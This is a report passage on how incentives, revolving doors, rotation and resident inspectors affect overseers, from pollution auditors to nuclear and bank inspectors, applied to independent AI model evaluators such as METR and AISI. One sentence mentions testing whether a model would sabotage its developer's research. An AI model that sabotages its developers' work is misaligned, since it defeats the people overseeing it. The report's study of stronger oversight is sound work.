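| Duflo and colleagues | Choice of auditor, pay and checks | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance | Real audit reports checked against repeat readings |
| Moore and colleagues, professional auditors | Who had supposedly hired them | 29% approval against 21% | None, but a measure of bias in hypothetical cases |
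| Cohn and colleagues | Questions about work or leisure | 58.2% reported wins against 51.6% | Coin tosses reported for money |
| Rahwan and colleagues | Questions about work or leisure | No significant difference | Coin tosses reported for money |
| Lowe | Castes of teammates and opponents | More friendship and trade among teammates | None |

The evidence that an audit's incentives and structure affect honest reporting is much stronger than the evidence that occupational identity does. The Gujarat experiment had a large effect on real reports, which the researchers could check, and factories polluted less as a result. The effect of bankers' identity was small and did not reappear at two other banks. But a few questions about work are a weak substitute for years of professional training, so these experiments cannot rule out that a strong professional culture would have a larger effect.

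The Gujarat experiment changed more than auditors' pay. Because plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, the auditors may also have stopped thinking of them as clients. Moore and colleagues' results suggest that this could improve judgement even if pay stayed the same. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for changing the whole relationship between auditor and company than for any particular bonus.

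The weak effect of pay in Moore and colleagues' laboratory is not necessarily a contradiction. Auditors who invent a reading can stop when lying becomes riskier or less profitable, but agents who sincerely overvalue a company cannot correct their estimate so easily, even for a bonus. An AI evaluator might fail in either way, by leaving out a result to protect future access or by honestly finding a developer's explanation more convincing than it deserves. Incentives would probably do more to prevent the omission than the misplaced confidence.

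Professional identity may also matter most for work that is hard to check. The engineers in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's reading, but they could not easily tell whether the auditor had looked hard for problems that were not on the list. None of these experiments measured that kind of effort.

### From smokestacks to AI models

A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instrument ten days later, but there is no comparable instrument for measuring whether Mythos 5.2 would sabotage its developer's research. A second team could rerun some of METR's tests or regrade a random fifth of its transcripts, which would catch careless or selective work. This would not catch a badly designed test, because repeating it would produce the same wrong answer.

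Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms to assign, while AI has only a few evaluators with experience of the most advanced models. Some of these are specialists, so a lottery could result in unsuitable assignments, such as SecureBio assessing hacking ability. A fund might instead choose at random among two or three qualified teams, excluding any that had assessed the same company the year before.

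If a plant refused an audit, the regulator in Gujarat could close it or cut off its electricity and water. AI developers can still turn away most outside testers, and moving fees into a pool would not change that. A scheme for AI would have to guarantee testers both access and pay.

The size of the improvement may not carry over either. False reports were so common under Gujarat's old system that there was a great deal to fix. Nobody has a similar estimate of how often AI evaluators soften or omit their findings.

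Paying for accuracy would be the riskiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. Auditors there earned more when their readings matched the engineers', which worked because the engineers could measure pollution well. AI evaluators paid for matching a second team would earn more by agreeing with it, even if both teams had missed the same fault. Organisers could instead base the bonus on faults they had planted themselves, since they would know the right answers, but evaluators might then concentrate on the kinds of fault that are easy to plant.

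## Statistical studies of inspectors who change jobs or rotate

Researchers can randomly assign auditors to factories, but they can't randomly choose which inspectors will hope for a job with the companies they inspect. To study the revolving door, they therefore usually use employment records to find out where inspectors went to work, then check how strict those inspectors were in their earlier jobs. The most detailed studies come from patent examination and finance, where researchers can link many decisions to the people who made them.

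### The trouble with comparing leavers and stayers

People who leave tend to differ from those who stay. In a hypothetical example, skilled testers would normally report 90 of every 100 faults in a model, and ordinary testers 70. Developers hire only skilled testers, who leave out five faults in the hope of an offer and so report 85. A researcher who compared leavers with stayers would conclude that the prospect of a job made testers stricter, although it had made them more lenient.

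The comparison can also suggest favouritism where there was none. If a patent examiner happens to receive a run of excellent applications from one law firm, the examiner will approve most of them, and may come to admire the firm and apply for a job there.

Leniency is hard to observe. Kempf (2017) points out in *The Job Rating Game* that researchers can link judges and regulators to individual decisions but don't know how harsh those decisions should have been. Some lenient decisions also leave no public record. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, does not release data on the companies it investigated but did not charge. An AI evaluator who decides not to follow up a strange transcript may leave as little evidence.

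Researchers have two main ways to address these problems. They can compare how the same person treated different companies, which removes the effect of differences between people in general skill or strictness. Or they can look for something that changed people's job prospects but had no other connection with their work, such as a hiring boom.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to recruit former examiners and pay them much more than the office does. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications from late 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

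Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower estimate comes from comparing how each examiner treated the future employer and other firms, and it accounts for some firms submitting better applications. Examiners could not easily favour a firm by picking its best applications, because the patent office assigns work within each technical speciality more or less at random.

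Three further results suggest that the examiners had jobs in mind:

- They were also lenient towards other firms near the one that hired them. Firms in the same ZIP code received about 5 percentage points more patents. An examiner who wants to work in a certain area can't know which firm there will have a vacancy, and so has reason to please several.
- The extra leniency towards future employers averaged about 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in years of weak growth.
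- Examiners who later left had granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they were also more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such tendency, so loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation.

The patents that examiners granted to future employers also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, and citations are a common though rough measure of quality. But the examiners who left were not bad at their jobs, since the patents they granted to other firms received roughly 6% to 9% more citations than those their colleagues granted.

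Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results don't imply any explicit deal. An examiner may just avoid annoying a potential employer they could soon apply to. A rule against trading favours would not cover this, which makes the problem harder to police.

A single AI tester probably has less power than a patent examiner. Examiners decide alone, and their supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny, while METR and AISI usually publish the work of teams. A team would give less protection if several of its members hoped to join the same developer.

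### Lawyers and analysts hired for their skill

SEC lawyers often leave to join law firms, some of which defend companies against the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. It measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

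As a group, these lawyers had been slightly tougher than the rest, if they differed at all. They had obtained larger damages in cases where the SEC collected any, but did not clearly differ on the other two measures. Lawyers who joined firms with more experience defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three. If a lawyer's future firm had defended two of the cases in the sample instead of one, damages were typically 28% higher. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely, although the last result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Firms that defend clients against the SEC apparently value lawyers who know how to build a strong case against a company.

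On some measures, however, lawyers who joined these specialist firms had been more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts may be worth more than legal skill in those jobs.

The study by deHaan and colleagues covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who helped a company avoid them. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before cases reached litigation. The study also left out the agency's leaders. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, considered the research on enforcement staff inconclusive, and according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad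 of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they argued that movement among the heads of SEC divisions may expose the agency to cultural bias. The best-known career moves in AI testing also involve founders and directors, whom the study of SEC lawyers did not cover.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms, much as AISI recruited its early leaders from developers. In a smaller sample, they found no systematic difference between these lawyers' cases and those of their colleagues. This is mildly reassuring about hiring from industry, but the lawyers had worked for firms that defend companies, which is a weaker tie than having worked for the company under investigation.

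Credit ratings offer a better measure of quality than legal penalties, because later events show whether a rating was too optimistic. Kempf linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. The ratings were for securities backed by pools of assets such as mortgages. Kempf judged accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. A second measure, based on investors' losses, gave similar results.

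About 27% of the analysts later joined a leading investment bank that arranged deals Moody's rated. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78% more likely to be hired, an increase of 5.5 percentage points.

Kempf tested whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts work harder by studying times when their chances of getting one changed. One test used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff. Another used departures among colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different products, since an analyst whose contemporaries are leaving for banks probably has better prospects too. In both tests, a one standard deviation increase in the chance of being hired appeared to improve accuracy by 38% to 44%. This is the most direct evidence for Che's theory that outside jobs can reward overseers for effort.

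However, Kempf compared analysts with others at the same agency, and the agencies' ratings of these securities were badly inflated before the financial crisis. An analyst could be more accurate than every colleague and still be far too optimistic. The study shows that banks rewarded the better analysts, but its comparison cannot test whether the agency's shared methods were sound.

Kempf also found evidence of favours. Analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, although optimism did not improve their overall chance of a bank job. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found a similar pattern among analysts who joined companies they had rated. Before these analysts moved, their ratings of their future employers were inflated compared with other agencies' ratings, but their ratings of other companies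 were not. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, about 10% of a standard deviation in ratings.

### Bank regulators' careers

If regulators went easy on banks in return for jobs, fewer should move to banks when enforcement is strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested this with about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators. They found that more people left for the private sector when and where regulators imposed more severe penalties, and even more people joined the regulators at those times.

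Lucca and colleagues think banks may want people who understand demanding rules, an explanation they call "regulatory schooling". If so, regulators would gain from making rules complicated. AI testers could face a similar temptation, since the harder an evaluation is to understand, the more a developer might pay someone who had helped design it.

The CVs provide only indirect evidence about leniency because they show staff movements in each state and year, not how any regulator treated a future employer. Lucca and colleagues accept that individual regulators may have done such favours. The CVs are more informative about retention. They show that 88% of people who started work at a regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The best educated tended to leave soonest.

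*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined what happened to financial firms after they hired former regulators. In the next quarter, the firms' risk fell significantly and they did more to manage it. The effect was strongest when the new employee came from an agency that directly monitored firms' risk. The hires may have caused the improvement, or firms that had already decided to be more careful may have sought people with the right experience. On the day a hire was announced, the firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% more than those of the rest of the industry. Investors therefore expected the firms to gain, but the rise does not show whether they valued expertise or influence.

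A developer might likewise become safer by hiring a good tester from AISI or METR. Studies that look only at what overseers did before they left would miss this benefit. But Shive and Forster did not measure how the former regulators had treated the firms that later hired them, so their results cannot rule out leniency.

### Why the studies disagree

Kempf has a convincing explanation for the mixed results. The same person can do careful work for years and still be generous to one company, so studies of everyone who leaves for industry tend to find that employers reward skill, while studies of how people treated their future employer tend to find favouritism.

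| Study | Results that fit the hope of a particular job | Results that fit a reward for skill |
|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann, patent examiners | 12.6% to 17.6% more patents for future employers | 6% to 9% more citations for their patents from other firms |
| deHaan and colleagues, SEC lawyers | Some weaker outcomes in Washington and before moves to firms with many former SEC staff | Tougher outcomes before moves to firms that often oppose the SEC |
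| Kempf, credit analysts | Optimism about a bank's deals made a job there more likely | More accurate analysts were 78% more likely to be hired |
| Lucca and colleagues, bank regulators | None, but the data could not reveal individual favours | More moves to industry when enforcement was strict |
| Shive and Forster, former regulators | Not measured | Lower risk at firms after they hired a former regulator |

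The balance between the two effects depends on how many employers an overseer can choose from. The analysts Kempf studied were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they were not rating at the time as one whose products they were, so most of them gained more from a reputation for accuracy than from pleasing one bank. AI testers have fewer employers to choose from. METR has assessed models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a METR researcher who moves to a leading developer will probably join one whose models METR has assessed. The evidence of favouritism may therefore apply more strongly to AI than to finance.

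### Two supervisors with one rating scale

Overseers can also reach different conclusions because they work for different bodies. Many American banks have two supervisors, the state that chartered them and a federal agency. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two take turns examining most of these banks every 12 or 18 months. Both use the CAMELS scale, which rates a bank's condition from 1 (best) to 5 based on factors such as capital, management and loan quality.

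Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this schedule in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013) to compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Because the schedule was fixed in advance, federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble, yet they rated banks more harshly. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of upgrades. Changing from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of that rating's typical variation over time. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners probably had the most discretion.

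Under federal supervision, the banks also disclosed more bad loans and held more capital. Some seem to have started tidying up their accounts before the federal examiners arrived. If so, the true difference in toughness was larger than the ratings suggest.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the gap mainly to two causes. State supervisors cared more about the local economy and were especially lenient where unemployment was high. They also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the revolving door as an explanation.

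Joint training could ease the skills shortage, but it would not make a state official care less about local jobs. AI testers' mandates differ in similar ways. If METR, CAISI and Anthropic agreed on a five-point scale for the risk of sabotage, they might still give the same model different scores, because METR aims to inform the public, CAISI also helps companies write standards, and Anthropic has a product to sell. The bank study is good evidence that a common task and scale do not overcome such differences. It is weaker evidence about a shared professional identity, because Agarwal and colleagues did not compare examiners who had a stronger shared identity with those who had a weaker one.

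More banks failed in states whose supervisors were lenient compared with federal ones, and the wider the gap between a bank's state and federal ratings, the more likely the bank was to fail later. Tougher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, but these failures suggest that state supervisors were often too slow to act. State regulators complained about some of the data and objected that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, which supervises some of the banks, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*.

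Disagreement between the supervisors was therefore a useful warning. If joint training had persuaded federal examiners to rate as generously as their state colleagues, the ratings would have been more consistent, but the warning would have been lost. AI testers could preserve such warnings by each recording their scores before discussing them, and by publishing any large differences.

### When the same inspector returns

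An inspector who knows a site can find things faster, but may also grow friendly with its managers or stop looking closely. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied auditors who check whether suppliers to large companies follow codes of conduct. According to a summary by Hugill and colleagues, the study covered nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide, and audit teams recorded fewer violations if they had visited the supplier before. They also recorded fewer if they had less experience or training, if all their members were men, or if the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

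Experience therefore seems to help auditors in general, while experience of one site seems to make them record fewer violations. However, a team may find fewer violations on its second visit simply because the supplier fixed the problems it found on the first.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah avoided this difficulty in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017) by using product recalls to judge inspections. A plant that has fixed its problems should have fewer recalls, and recalls are hard for an inspector or plant manager to manipulate. They studied medical device plants inspected by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to DOTmed (2017), the study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years.

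An investigator's findings predicted later recalls well on their first visit to a plant, but were much less reliable on repeat visits. Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that the risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the investigator concluded. Familiarity may affect plants as well as investigators. Siemsen suggested in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that plants may relax their standards once managers know the investigator.

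The researchers estimated that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. That figure is a projection, because the FDA did not try rotation as an experiment. If managers tended to send the same investigator back to plants that worried them, repeat visits would be associated with more recalls even if familiarity did no harm. The study also provides little evidence about long relationships. Of the 1,570 repeat visits listed in an appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, 1,285 were an investigator's second visit to the plant and only 285 were a third or later visit.

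AI models change much faster than factories, which could make an evaluator's familiarity with a developer more valuable. An evaluator who has spent months learning how Anthropic monitors its agents may notice a small change that a newcomer would miss. But METR's embedded evaluators also get to know their hosts better than the FDA's investigators did, because they see them every working day instead of only during visits.

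### Rules the results favour

The evidence for limiting repeat assignments is fairly good. Two studies in different industries found that inspections were less reliable or less critical when the same people returned, and one of them measured an outcome that inspectors did not control. Neither study assigned inspectors at random, so the benefit of rotation is still an estimate. Rotation also can't make up for bad incentives, since false reports were common in Gujarat despite its limit on repeat audits.

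An evaluation organisation could rotate staff without losing all their knowledge by replacing a few at a time. If METR's six embedded evaluators each served for 18 months and two of them changed every six months, four would always have at least six months' experience. METR would need to find four new people a year, which is a lot for a small organisation. It could also move experienced evaluators from one developer to another, if the developers' confidentiality terms allowed it.

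The evidence for cooling-off periods is weaker, because none of these studies compared overseers who faced a ban with similar overseers who did not. The patent and credit-rating results show a problem that a ban might reduce. But Kempf warns that a broad ban would also remove a strong incentive to do accurate work, and prefers one that covers only companies an analyst has recently rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann add that restrictions could deter talented people from joining the agency, which would hurt bodies such as AISI and CAISI that already pay much less than developers. In AI, even Kempf's narrower ban could cover nearly every leading developer, because the same few testers assess them all. A short ban that applied only to companies a tester had personally assessed would do less damage, though the patent results suggest that some testers would still be lenient towards other possible employers.

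Checking the work of people who leave would deter fewer recruits. Since 2010 American law has required credit rating agencies to disclose when an analyst joins a company the analyst helped to rate, and to review that analyst's earlier ratings. AISI or METR could ask a second tester to regrade a sample of a colleague's transcripts whenever that colleague left for a developer. The evidence that analysts inflated ratings before moving suggests that a departing tester's earlier work is worth checking, but it does not show that such checks prevent leniency.

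The evidence for mixed teams is mostly indirect. The supply-chain study found that all-male teams recorded fewer violations, but it did not test teams drawn from different kinds of organisation, and teams that include women may differ in other ways. The bank study is a closer comparison. State and federal supervisors both supervised banks in every period before they began taking turns, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient after the change. This is a reason for AISI and METR to both test each important model rather than alternate. It does not show that they should work as a single team, because the two bank supervisors kept separate employers and mandates.

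## Shared careers and resident inspectors in defence, nuclear power and banking

State and federal bank examiners kept separate careers as well as separate employers. The American armed forces have done the opposite since 1986, when Congress made service outside an officer's own branch a normal requirement for becoming a general or admiral. American nuclear plants have lent one another staff as inspectors since soon after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the largest banks have long had government examiners working in their buildings. None of these arrangements was an experiment, but unlike METR's placement at Anthropic, all have lasted long enough for problems to appear.

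### Promotion through service with other branches

Until the 1980s, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each trained, posted and promoted their own officers. Ambitious officers avoided joint posts, which serve several branches at once, because they did little for a career. In 1980 the military tried to rescue American hostages in Iran with Army commandos, Navy helicopters, Marine pilots and Air Force transport planes, but the full force never rehearsed the whole mission together. The mission ended in a collision that killed eight men. *Joint Management Process*, a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, traces the 1980s reform to concerns about joint operations and to a personnel system that failed to fill joint posts with suitably talented and trained officers.

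Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, officers had to complete a full tour in a joint post before they could become generals or admirals. The original minimum tour for colonels and below was three and a half years, according to GAO's *Joint Officer Management*. Congress also set promotion targets for lower ranks, including that officers on the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior military officer, should be promoted at least as often as those at their own branch's headquarters. Officers who completed joint education and then a joint tour could become "joint specialists", and the Act reserved some critical posts for them.

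Joint education has two phases. Officers take the first at one of the branches' own schools, either full time for a year or part time over several. In the second, they study with officers from other branches for at least three months, mostly at a college in Norfolk, Virginia. The defence secretary can waive the joint-tour requirement for doctors, lawyers, chaplains and some scientists, and for anyone else whose promotion is necessary "for the good of the service".

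GAO's *Military Personnel* (2002) examined the results after 16 years. About half of mid-ranking officers had served in at least one joint post. The share of new generals and admirals with joint experience rose from 51% in 1995 to 80% in 1999, though by 2001 one in four again needed a waiver. The branches also met their promotion targets more often:

| Officers | Targets met, 1988–1994 | Targets met, 1995–2001 |
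|---|---|---|
| On the Joint Staff | 63% | 92% |
| Joint specialists | 50% | 74% |
| In other joint posts | 50% | 71% |

Some branches changed more than others. In 14 years the Navy never met its target for promoting officers to captain from ordinary joint posts, while the Air Force met its equivalent target ten times. In 2001 the Navy also left a third of its places at the Norfolk college empty, while the Air Force filled nearly all of its places.

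The targets for joint specialists backfired. Because the law required the branches to promote specialists quickly, the Defense Department became selective about who could be one. The number of specialists fell by 56% between 1990 and 1997, and by 2002 about 2,700 officers had met the requirements without receiving the title. Many officers didn't want the title because they feared repeated joint postings would keep them away from the branch that decided their promotions. In 2001 joint specialists held only 331 of the 808 critical posts. Other officers held 311, and the rest were vacant.

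Training also suffered from disputes over time and money. An officer's own branch paid for the second phase if the officer took it before starting a joint post; otherwise the joint organisation paid. One chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff refused to release people for long courses once they had arrived, expecting the branches to train them first. The branches still did not do so, and only a third of the officers in joint posts in 2001 had completed both phases. About a quarter of the graduates GAO surveyed thought the second phase had little or no importance, and critics in its discussion groups called the course too long and repetitive.

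Some evidence suggests that the Act improved the quality of people in joint posts. By 1989 they generally equalled or exceeded headquarters staff on key measures of quality, according to GAO's *DOD's Implementation of Joint Officer Personnel Policies*, although Army and Air Force colonels and Navy captains were weaker in some respects. It is harder to show that the armed forces fought better as a result. Supporters often cite the 1991 Gulf War, but the Act also gave regional commanders much more authority over forces from every branch, which could have improved cooperation even if careers had stayed the same.

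Congress has since loosened the rules. *10 USC 662* now compares the promotion rates of joint qualified officers (formerly joint specialists) with those of all officers of their rank and branch, instead of with those of headquarters staff. According to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, Congress also dropped the annual report on promotion rates in 2014, which has made it harder to see whether joint service still helps a career.

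American intelligence agencies copied the idea after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which several agencies had failed to prevent partly because they did not share what they knew. A 2004 law required the new director of national intelligence to set up rotations between agencies, and Congress named Goldwater-Nichols as the model. Civilians now generally need at least a year in another agency, or equivalent experience, to reach the senior ranks. The director has less control over these civilians than the defence secretary has over officers, because most of the agencies belong to other departments.

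All four military branches answer to the defence secretary and the president, who can order an unwilling branch to release people and can refuse to promote its candidates. No one has this authority over all three of Anthropic, METR and AISI. If they agreed to value time spent in one another's organisations, any of them could ignore the agreement when it needed a particular person, as the military branches did with waivers even under a common commander.

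The military's experience also covers only cooperation. The Army does not decide whether the Navy's ships are safe enough to sail, so these careers show that promotion rules can get people to serve elsewhere, but not whether those people would criticise an organisation that once hosted them.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water. They recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

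By the end of 1979 the American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and check one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Roughly every two years, an INPO team spends about two weeks at each plant watching people work. Some of its members are peer evaluators on loan from other plants, who take ideas and criticisms back to their own plants. Plants also lend staff to INPO for longer periods. These loans are probably the closest existing model for rotations among AI testers.

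INPO also accredits the plants' training programmes. Each plant keeps its own instructors, but a separate board, which includes people from outside the industry, decides whether the plant's courses meet the common standard. Reactor operators still need a licence from the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, and it keeps its evaluations confidential so that staff will speak openly. Rees describes how it used embarrassment instead, by showing chief executives the ratings of everyone's plants, by name, in front of their peers at a yearly meeting. The industry's insurer later tied premiums to the ratings.

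Embarrassment did not always work. For years, INPO warned the owner of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, about poor management. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the company's leaders, and its top executives soon left. In Rees's account, peer pressure depended on companies knowing that a regulator might step in if it failed.

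The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has resident inspectors, who have offices at the plants but work for the government. It began placing them in 1978 and extended the programme after Three Mile Island. An inspector can generally stay at one site for no more than seven years, and NRC employees cannot own shares in the companies they regulate. The NRC uses accreditation by the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a sign of good training, but it kept its inspectors separate from INPO's and continued to make its own ratings.

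American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for this improvement in reliability, since it spread good practice and every plant took part. But the NRC also tightened its rules during this period, companies replaced faulty equipment, and operators gained experience. No similar group of plants operated without INPO, so nobody can say how much it contributed.

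Rees's title comes from nuclear executives' belief, after Three Mile Island, that an accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the NRC against the whole industry. American law also requires every reactor operator to contribute if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, and in 1988 Congress raised the maximum contribution to US$63 million per reactor.

In the 1980s most nuclear companies were regulated monopolies in their own areas, so a company in Ohio could help one in Georgia run its reactor better without losing customers. Many states later opened their electricity markets to competition. Catherine Hausman (*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, 2014) found no general decline in safety at plants that moved from regulated utilities to independent owners, and improvement on some measures. Monopoly may therefore have mattered more for founding INPO than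 for keeping it going. By the time competition arrived, though, the companies had worked together for nearly 20 years under a strong regulator.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten away about 17 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the water, at around 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency systems to keep the core from overheating.

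The corrosion developed over several years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant and INPO's teams visited it. The many signs included rust and boric acid that kept clogging filters inside the containment building, and reddish deposits running down the lid, photographed in 2000. In a 2004 review, the GAO found that NRC inspectors had known about several of these signs but had not understood their importance. The NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer.

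Part of the explanation is that engineers in the company, the wider industry and the NRC generally shared the mistaken belief that boric acid would dry into harmless crystals on a lid that hot. More inspectors with the same training might well have drawn the same conclusion from the deposits. France's national electricity company had found cracks in the same kind of part in 1991 and chose to replace its reactor lids. American companies and the NRC knew about the French cracks but judged them not to be an urgent danger.

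In late 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December. The company objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision, although the agency's chairman disputed that. The company had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections of the lid. It paid US$28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution, and juries later convicted two people who had worked at the plant.

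Davis-Besse therefore had much of what reformers want for AI: accredited training, visiting peers, resident inspectors who changed sites, and a regulator with the power to close it. These safeguards failed to catch a fault that grew for years. But this was one plant out of more than 60, and one conspicuous failure is weak evidence of how many smaller ones the system prevented. It is better evidence of what to add to such a system. Someone trained elsewhere, such as a corrosion specialist or a French engineer, might have questioned the assumption about dry acid. In AI testing, a team that had not taken the common course could question shared assumptions in the same way.

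### Examiners inside the largest banks

American regulators place examiners inside the largest banks because they are too complicated to understand from occasional visits. Examiners read internal reports, attend meetings and question managers, and they have the legal power to demand records. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the banks at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. In the late spring of 2009, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to investigate why the New York Fed had not acted sooner, according to Beim's later testimony to the Senate (Beim, 2014).

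Beim's confidential report described examiners who deferred too much to banks, so they looked less aggressively for problems and followed them up less forcefully. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Examiners relied on good relationships to do their jobs and often thought a non-confrontational style would help, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*.

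Senior officials asked Beim to delete that remark. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that he refused, saying that they were embarrassed and had given no argument for deleting it. As an outsider, he could refuse more easily than an employee could. The report became public only because the official inquiry into the crisis released it in 2011.

Beim relied mainly on what people at one institution said about their own culture. Their accounts are good evidence that examiners felt pressure to be agreeable, but they cannot show how many bad decisions the pressure caused. PropertyCasualty360 also quotes his finding that the New York Fed was too risk-averse to respond quickly to new challenges. An examiner might therefore have stayed quiet because they feared their superiors rather than because they liked the bankers.

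Some reforms were under way before Beim finished, as the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, described in a speech in October 2009 (Federal Reserve, 2009). That spring the Federal Reserve had tested how 19 large banks would cope with a severe recession, using common assumptions and teams of specialists who were not based at any one bank. It made such comparisons, known as horizontal reviews, a regular part of supervision. It also gave officials in Washington and at other regional Reserve Banks more say over the largest firms, so the team inside a bank had less control over how that bank was judged.

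The New York Fed also hired more specialists from outside. One of them, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, joined in 2011 and worked on its team at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed fired her after seven months, citing her performance, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded 46 hours of conversations, and in some of them colleagues discussed how to avoid confronting the bank.

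In November 2014 Beim testified at a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing, recorded in *Improving Financial Institution Supervision*. In an opening statement, the subcommittee's chairman, Sherrod Brown, said that troubling reports suggested a return to "business as usual". That week the Federal Reserve announced a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached its senior officials. Regulators also considered moving resident examiners out of the banks' buildings, but Bloomberg News reports that this plan ended under President Trump.

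Rotating examiners also has drawbacks. JPMorgan Chase lost more than US$6 billion in 2012 on trades by its chief investment office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed staff had recommended a full examination of that office in 2010 but never carried it out. The New York Fed team reorganised in 2011, and the people who left took much of its knowledge of the office with them. An organisation that regularly moves its inspectors needs to record unresolved concerns and make someone responsible for them.

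Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 suggests that supervisors still hesitated to act after the reforms. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. It was much smaller than the banks Beim had studied, so its failure was not a direct test of the changes in New York.

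### Four differences from AI

Defence, nuclear power and banking each had something that AI testing lacks:

| | Defence | Nuclear power | Banking | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common superior | Yes | No | No | No |
| Direct competition | For budgets and influence | Little when INPO began | Strong among banks | Strong among developers |
| Regulator with power to stop unsafe work | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | In the EU, but no general power in the US or Britain |
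| Known standard of good work | Partial | Fairly strong | Partial | Weak |

Without a common superior, AI organisations would need some other reason to keep a promise to exchange staff. Nuclear companies had such a reason, because leaving INPO would have raised their insurance costs and attracted the NRC's attention. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a law requiring developers to hire evaluators with a recognised qualification. Illinois's audit law partly does this but does not name a qualification.

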